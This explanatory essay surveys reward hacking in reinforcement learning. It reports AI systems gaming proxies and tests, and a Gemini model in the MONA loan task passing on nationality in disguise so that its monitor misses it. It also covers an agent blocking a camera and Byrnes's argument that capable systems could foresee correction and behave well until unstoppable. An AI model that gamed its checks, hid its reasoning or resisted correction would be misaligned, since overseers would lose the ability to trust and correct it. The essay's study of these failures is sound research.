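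In one traffic simulation, a program controls some of the cars that join a motorway from a side road. The city wants short journeys, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge smoothly, but larger ones stopped their cars on the side road so that motorway traffic never had to slow down. Suppose 19 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If merging slows every car to 25 metres per second, the average speed is 25. If the waiting car stays on the side road and never arrives, while the others drive at 30, the average is 28.5.

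In four of the five cases, the true reward fell abruptly once the network passed a certain size, because the larger network had found a different kind of strategy. Small-scale tests can therefore mislead engineers. A weaker optimiser may improve both the score and the real result, which gives them confidence in a score that no longer reflects the real result once they upgrade the software. In some of the simulations, giving the program finer control or better measurements also lowered the true reward.

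Checking that the proxy and the true reward are usually correlated would not have prevented this. Pan and colleagues found a clear positive correlation in most of their tests, including some where hacking occurred. Such a correlation applies to the situations a policy normally gets into, but optimisation can lead the policy into others, where the correlation may not hold.

Not every case in the study is a clear failure. In the insulin simulation, larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which counts as a worse result in the study because the true reward was the cost of treatment. A patient who could afford the insulin might well prefer the lower risk. In the Atari game, larger networks did better on both measures, although some programs exploited a bug that kept their plane motionless at the start of a level.

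The team also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. On each of five test problems, the best of three detectors ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one 71% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But each detector scored below 60% on at least one problem, and an engineer would not know in advance which one to use. The comparison also flags any unusual behaviour, even if it is an improvement.

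### Good moves that look like mistakes

In the second game of the 2016 match in Seoul, AlphaGo's 37th move looked like a blunder to top players. After the game, they understood that it was brilliant. No human supervisor could have predicted how useful the move would be, but nobody had to, because the rules of Go determine the winner.

Outside games, a high score may not show that an unusual strategy is a good one. Suppose a program starts heating a furnace in an odd rhythm that saves 5% of the fuel. It may have discovered something about heat that engineers had missed, or it may be cracking the furnace lining, which the score doesn't include. The score would be the same in either case, so an engineer who can't explain the rhythm has no good way to tell which is happening.

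Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue in *MONA* that this undermines the usual remedy for reward hacking, which is to notice the bad behaviour and correct the score. They worry most about hacks that need several steps, none of which earns the high score by itself. An early step may interfere with the measurements used to judge later ones.

### Approval in place of results

MONA stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". It changes what a program maximises when it chooses an action a in state s:

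Ordinary reinforcement learning: r(s,a) + expected later rewards

MONA: r(s,a) + approval(s,a)

Here r is the immediate reward, and the approval is a supervisor's judgement of how much the action will help in future, made without seeing what follows. The program can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the supervisor. AlphaZero's training, by contrast, uses the result of a game to judge every move that led to it.

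A maintenance program might move a vibration sensor to a quieter part of a machine, which reduces output by 5 units. A week later, the sensor no longer triggers a service that would have reduced output by 200. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the move with −5 + 200 = 195, so the program learns to make it. MONA doesn't count the later gain. If the supervising engineer sees no benefit in moving the sensor and gives the move an approval of 0, it is worth −5 and the program learns to leave the sensor alone, even if the engineer doesn't suspect anything.

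MONA would not automatically solve the problem in the earlier 90-day score example, because skipping a service is a single decision. The engineer would have to recognise the value of the service and include it in the approval. With the same correction to its reward, an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning would service the machine too.

The team, all from Google DeepMind, compared the two methods on three tasks that they had designed to invite hacking. Both methods received the same rewards at each step:

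| Task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Wrote tests that were too easy, then poor programs | Wrote better programs, despite a lower score in training |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on it | Passed on the nationality in a disguised form | Decided without using nationality |
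| Push one block into a hole while a camera watches | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Pushed in one block |

The first two tasks used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the loan task, the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their finances only 70% of the time, so using nationality improved the score. A second model monitored the summaries and penalised any mention of nationality. Both methods almost completely avoided these penalties, so they looked equally honest in the monitor's reports. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the decisions of the program with ordinary training got much worse, while MONA's were unaffected.

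The experiment shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce hidden reasoning, but not that the monitor caused the first program to hide its reasoning. In one run the team accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the program still disguised the information. The researchers think the language model already tended to avoid the subject before training.

In the camera task, a small grid world, the team varied the program's horizon, which is how many steps ahead it optimised. Each block in the hole earned 1 point and each step lost 0.01, so a second block was worth up to 100 extra steps. With long horizons, the program learned to block the camera. With accurate approval, a horizon of one step was enough for it to do the task properly. When the team added random errors to the approval, very short horizons failed, but with an intermediate horizon the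 program still did the task without hacking.

These are small demonstrations. The two language-model tasks had only two steps each, and in the programming task the researchers told the model to write incorrect code at first, so that training had something to improve.

The approval must also be based on a forecast. In one version of the loan task, the team based it on how the decision turned out when a fixed copy of the program made it. The program began disguising nationality again, because doing so improved the copy's decisions. Factory managers would be tempted to make the same mistake, since measured results seem more objective than an engineer's opinion.

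MONA reduces performance. Farquhar and colleagues say that move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn with it, because a supervisor would not have approved the move. They do not recommend the method for current systems, where they think better monitoring is enough. MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks, and a program can still gain by persuading its supervisor that a bad action is good. Designers therefore need to keep each step small enough for someone to judge.

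ENEOS did something similar at its chemical plant in Yokkaichi, where engineers trained the program further if they couldn't explain its decisions. The company may have missed some useful discoveries as a result. That was probably worth it for one distillation column, where a mistake can be expensive and the program saved plenty of steam anyway.

### Language models that have to pass tests

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. The tests play a similar role to the game rules in AlphaZero's training, but they cover only a sample of what a program should do, while the rules of chess define what winning is. AlphaProof's proof checker is much closer to the rules of chess because it examines every step of a proof.

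*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a simple example of an incomplete check. A language model has to translate six digits into pairs of digits, using a rule in its instructions. The full answer has 12 digits, each a 1 or a 2, but the checker tests only the last pair. A model that guesses at random would get the whole answer right once in 4,096 attempts and the last pair right once in four. It would earn the reward 1,024 times as often as it would if the checker tested the full answer, and it would have no incentive to get the first ten digits right.

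Tests for real software are more thorough, but *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out that even a correct result may not be legitimate. Tests can show that a repair works but not how the model arrived at it. The model might have found the published solution or interfered with the tests. The researchers reviewed the behaviour of coding agents for such shortcuts, and cut off network access in tasks that could be solved without it. Removing the opportunity for a shortcut works whatever the model has learned, but only if someone has noticed the shortcut.

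It is hard to measure how often models cheat when an honest solution and a shortcut both pass. One benchmark, ImpossibleBench, uses tests that contradict the task, so a model can pass only by cheating and the pass rate equals the cheating rate. But that rate applies to impossible tasks, and a model may cheat much less when it can solve the problem properly. The rate in training also depends on how many loopholes the tasks contain, so there is no single figure for how often language models game their tests.

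*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used this benchmark to test whether training a model's character protects it from learning to reward hack. The researchers trained versions of an open model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow a set of rules or values, then applied reinforcement learning on coding tasks that contained loopholes. The character training did not prevent reward hacking. The models were tested on tasks they had not been trained on, which suggests that they had learned something more general than a few specific tricks. But cheating on new coding tasks is very different from, say, lying to users, and a model could do one without the other.

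Another possible remedy is to change the instructions. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) compares several versions, including one that forbids reward hacks and one that tells the model to use them to expose flaws in the tasks. Under the second, a model that cheats is following instructions, so training rewards the cheating but not disobedience. Neither version fixes the tests, and a hack that passes them earns the same reward under both.

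Random audits can reduce the average reward for cheating, but they need to be frequent or carry a high penalty. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a model can solve a hard task honestly half the time, for an average of 0.5. Cheating always passes, but an auditor catches it 10% of the time. If the auditor only cancels the reward, cheating still earns 0.9 on average. The penalty has to exceed 4 before honest work earns more. For an easy task that the model always solves, cancelling the reward is enough. Audits are therefore least effective on the hard problems where a developer most needs the model to improve.

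### Should AI learn mainly from experience?

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, thinks AI should return to learning mostly by trial and error. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that imitating people cannot produce superhuman ability in many important fields, and that useful human data is running out. Their main recent example is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated another 100 million by itself.

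Silver and Sutton acknowledge that AlphaZero and similar programs did not transfer from simulations to the real world, where goals are many and vague. Language models solved part of that problem by learning a huge range of tasks from human text. But developers then trained them on human ratings, and a person who rates a plan before anyone tries it will mark down good ideas that seem strange. Silver and Sutton want rewards that measure consequences instead. A program that helps someone get fit might learn from their heart rate, sleep and step count, and a program that teaches Spanish might learn from the student's exam results.

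Silver and Sutton see the possibility of discovering strategies that nobody understands as a reason to use consequences. MONA, which Silver's colleagues at Google DeepMind developed, takes nearly the opposite approach. It deliberately ignores consequences because a program might achieve them through such strategies.

They propose a reward that can change, instead of a single fixed measure to be maximised forever. A neural network would combine many measurements into the reward, and feedback from the user would adjust the combination. If a program told to make paperclips began to cause distress, people's reactions would change its reward long before it had used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people set each other targets and revise any that somebody exploits, and they concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also accept that programs acting independently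 for long periods would give people fewer chances to intervene.

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that powerful future systems will probably rely on reinforcement learning. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that the proposed rewards would make such systems extremely dangerous. A program can raise a step count by attaching the user's fitness tracker to a machine that shakes paint. If the reward includes the user's satisfaction, a sufficiently capable program could force or manipulate the user into expressing it. Byrnes calls the possible mixtures of measurements a "snake pit", and adjusting the mixture does not help if every one rewards something harmful.

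Developers have so far dealt with reward hacking by switching the program off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this to work for quite a while and make a lot of money. He thinks it will fail once a program can plan well enough to foresee the correction, because being switched off or changed would interfere with its goals. The program might then behave well until nobody could stop it. A program trained on human text has some tendency to act like a decent person, but one that learned only from rewards would lack this tendency unless its designers found a reward that produced it. Byrnes believes a suitable reward probably exists but says nobody knows what it is.

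The central disagreement is whether people could still correct the reward after a mistake. They almost certainly could for a program that runs a cooling plant, because it has no means of resisting. The main difficulty there is noticing the mistake, for example when a breakdown comes after the scoring period. Silver and Sutton offer little reason to think that a system that plans better than its designers would accept correction. Byrnes's case is also an argument, not an experimental result, and his near-certainty that such a system would be hostile goes further than the evidence. But his objection to the proposed reward doesn't depend on that certainty, because user feedback is itself a measurement that a program can game.

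Byrnes considers MONA too restrictive because he thinks highly capable AI will probably need long-term goals. In a comment below his post, he also guessed that AI companies would soon correct the dishonesty that reinforcement learning had produced in language models at the time, without needing new ideas. The 2026 studies of coding models show that researchers were still working on the problem more than a year later, although the studies often used tasks with deliberate loopholes. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes predicts that failures of this kind will become serious again in future systems because their rewards will be written in code rather than ordinary language.

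Sutton and Silver have both since set out to build the kind of system they proposed. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sutton is working on an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts of power. Silver left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest first funding round. Alexandre Laterre, whose Ranked Reward let a packing program compete with its own past scores, was among those who joined in September. Sequoia, an investor in the company, describes the planned system as a "superlearner" that will discover all its knowledge through experience, without first training on human data (Huang and Lin, *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*). The system would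 therefore lack the human habits that Byrnes considers the main reason to trust today's language models.

In the interview *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver proposes to address the safety problem by developing the technology in simulations, where researchers can watch how an agent treats others, including less intelligent ones. Simulations would reveal many bad rewards before they did any damage. They would be less useful against an agent that could tell it was in a simulation, or whose harmful behaviour took longer to appear than the simulation lasted. A 90-day simulation of the machine described earlier, for instance, would show it running perfectly without a service.
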